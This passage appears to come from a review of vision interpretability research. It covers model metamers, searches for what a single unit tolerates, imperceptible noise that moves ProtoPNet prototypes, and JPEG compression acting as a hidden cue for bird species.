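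| Network | No extra term | Human-leaning term | Adversarial term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, standard | 0.0 | 21.1 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 63.3 | 79.0 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, standard | 0.0 | 16.3 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, adversarially trained | 51.0 | 45.8 | 14.0 |

The standard networks appear to share some human invariances when the human-leaning term is used, but the other columns show almost no sign of this. Feather and colleagues likewise found that a term for smoothness made metamers easier to recognise, though less so than adversarial training did. Nanda and colleagues recommend leaving out the extra term when comparing models, because the human-leaning one partly builds in the agreement with people that the comparison is meant to measure.

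The adversarial column has a similar weakness. The extra term pushes images away from the photograph as measured by LPIPS, and LPIPS is also used to score them, so the low scores are partly a product of the design. People might see more resemblance than LPIPS measures, but human judges saw only the images made without an extra term. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, they judged 99.5% of those images to be closer to the photograph, compared with 53.6% under LPIPS.

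That 99.5% can be consistent with the finding by Feather and colleagues that metamers from the late layers of adversarially trained models are still hard to recognise, because the tasks were different. A faint resemblance is enough to choose a photograph over pure noise, but participants in the metamer study had to name the object without seeing the photograph.

Nanda and colleagues report that the starting image made little difference. However, their published check compares only two kinds of random noise, so it doesn't show what would happen if the search began from another photograph. It also uses the adversarial term, which gives most networks scores close to zero whatever the starting point. The largest change was in the adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose score fell from 14.0% to 3.5%.

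They also found that removing colour changes from the training of a network that learned without labels did not significantly affect its match with people. Training with altered colours may teach a network to tolerate a new hue, but it did not bring the network's other invariances closer to human ones.

### Searching for what a single unit tolerates

A metamer matches a whole layer, so it does not show what any one concept tolerates. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, search for images that keep one unit's activation steady while everything else changes as much as possible. Starting from a reference image r that strongly activates the unit, they look for an image x that meets two goals:

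make ‖A(x) − A(r)‖ large and |a(x) − a(r)| small.

Here, a is the unit's activation, and A is either the pixels or the activations at an earlier layer. An image generator turns lists of 4,096 numbers into pictures, and the search repeatedly varies the lists that work best. The generator was trained on natural images, which keeps the results from becoming pure noise.

The main experiment used 77 units in the last layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, each representing a class, such as "cup". When the search pushed the pixels away from the reference, the images ended up at an average distance of 271 from it, on a scale where an all-black and an all-white picture are 388 apart, and the units' activations fell by 34%. This means the units are not strictly invariant, though the paper calls the drop minor, and extreme rotations, shifts and changes of size did lower activation more while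 changing the pixels less.

When the search pushed the pixels away, the pictures changed mainly in brightness and contrast. Pushing a middle layer away changed texture and colour, and pushing a late layer away tended to change the viewpoint or the number of objects.

Twenty-five people then sorted such images into 12 categories. They recognised the adversarially trained network's images better than the standard network's at every layer the search targeted. The gap narrowed in later layers, because the adversarially trained network's images became less recognisable and the standard network's became more recognisable.

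Someone who looked only at the images that most strongly activated the adversarially trained network's units would have missed this problem. People recognised those images about as well as ordinary photographs, which would have suggested that the units matched human categories closely.

People in this study judged images made for class units. Tausani and colleagues also generated images for units in the middle of the network, where a bird's-head detector is more likely to be. Showing people those images would test concepts of object parts more directly.

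### A head prototype on a bird's stomach

The opposite approach is to search for changes that people cannot see but that affect the model. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) did this for ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*. They argue that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if the patches it scores as similar are the same ones that people see as similar.

Researchers trained ProtoPNets on the CUB bird dataset, then added noise to the test photographs that was too faint for people to see but designed to change which part of the image best matched a prototype. In one example, a head prototype matched the bird's head in the original photograph but its stomach in the altered copy, with even higher similarity. The network still identified the species correctly.

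To find out how often this works, the researchers tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes in 200 correctly classified photographs. They succeeded with at least one of the five in 99.5% of photographs for a network with a ResNet-18 backbone, and in 93.0% for one with a ResNet-34. The success rate for single prototypes would be lower. If the five moved independently, a rate of about 65% for each would be enough to give 99.5% per photograph.

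Adversarial training lowered the two figures to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also reduced accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3% with the first backbone and from 79.6% to 58.8% with the second.

This example combines both kinds of disagreement. The stomach looks the same to people before and after the change, but its similarity to the prototype rises sharply. The network then matches a stomach to a head, although people see two different parts. The test is also stricter than the stability score because it looks for the worst case instead of using random noise, so a prototype that random noise rarely moves may still be easy to move on purpose.

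### When compression gives away the species

A second experiment used JPEG compression, which shrinks image files and leaves slight traces in the picture. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed all the training photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species, chosen at random. A real dataset could acquire such a pattern by accident if photographs of different species came from different sources. The researchers describe the traces as barely perceptible but did not test this with people.

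In the examples shown, similarity to the best-matching prototype dropped sharply when the network was given an uncompressed photograph of a species it had only seen in compressed ones. This could happen even if the prototype stayed on the same part of the bird.

The evidence on accuracy is more systematic. The three networks scored between 80.2% and 82.1% when the test photographs were compressed in the same pattern as in training, and between 44.8% and 49.6% when none were compressed. Half of the photographs were uncompressed in both tests, so almost all of the loss must come from the other half. If the two halves were equally easy to begin with, accuracy on that other half fell to between 9% and 18%. The networks had evidently learned to use compression to narrow the choice to 100 species.

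The explanations did not reveal this, because a picture of a prototype still shows part of a bird. Randomly compressing photographs of every species during training largely solved the problem and made the similarities less erratic. After this change, accuracy was 76.3% to 77.7% on uncompressed photographs and one or two percentage points lower on the compressed pattern.

Barely visible differences could also affect the measures researchers use to judge concepts, such as the C²-score, which relies on DINOv2 to judge sameness. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* (2025) reports that some versions of DINOv2 closely match people's responses to clearly visible contrast, but match them much less well for contrast near the limit of what people can see.

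### How a unit can pass every photograph test

Suppose a unit that detects heads adds the evidence for a head's outline to 100 times the strength of a faint pixel pattern that never appears in photographs. For an ordinary head, the outline contributes 10 and the pattern contributes 0, so the activation is 10. Recolouring or turning the head leaves the activation at 10 as long as the outline evidence stays the same, so the unit seems to respond just as a person would.

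The unit also outputs 10 for an image of noise with no outline but a pattern strength of 0.1, although people see no head in it. It outputs 2 for a photograph of a head with a pattern strength of −0.08, although people see no change. The unit has an invariance and a sensitivity that people lack, and no number of recoloured or rotated photographs would reveal either.

### Do such images matter?

One objection is that a bird classifier will never be given these images. If photographs never contain the faint pattern, the unit in the example works perfectly well as a head detector. Feather and colleagues accept part of this. They point out that models often resemble people on natural images and sounds, and that many functions can fit the same training data but behave differently elsewhere.

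The objection is convincing if the aim is to predict errors on ordinary photographs, for which metamers are poor evidence, but weaker if the aim is to say what a unit detects. "This unit detects heads" and "this unit detects heads or a certain faint pattern" fit the photographs equally well, but researchers who optimise or edit images to study a unit can easily produce pictures for which the two descriptions predict different responses. Networks also don't inevitably disagree with people about unfamiliar images, since adversarial training and blurring both made metamers more recognisable to people.

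The objection applies to noise designed for one photograph, which will not occur by chance, but it applies less to compression, because compressed files are common. Hoffmann and colleagues are most concerned about medical images. Anyone can see the mistake when a network matches a prototype of a bird's head to a bird's stomach, but a doctor trying to learn about a disease from a network's explanation may be unable to tell that it points to the wrong place.
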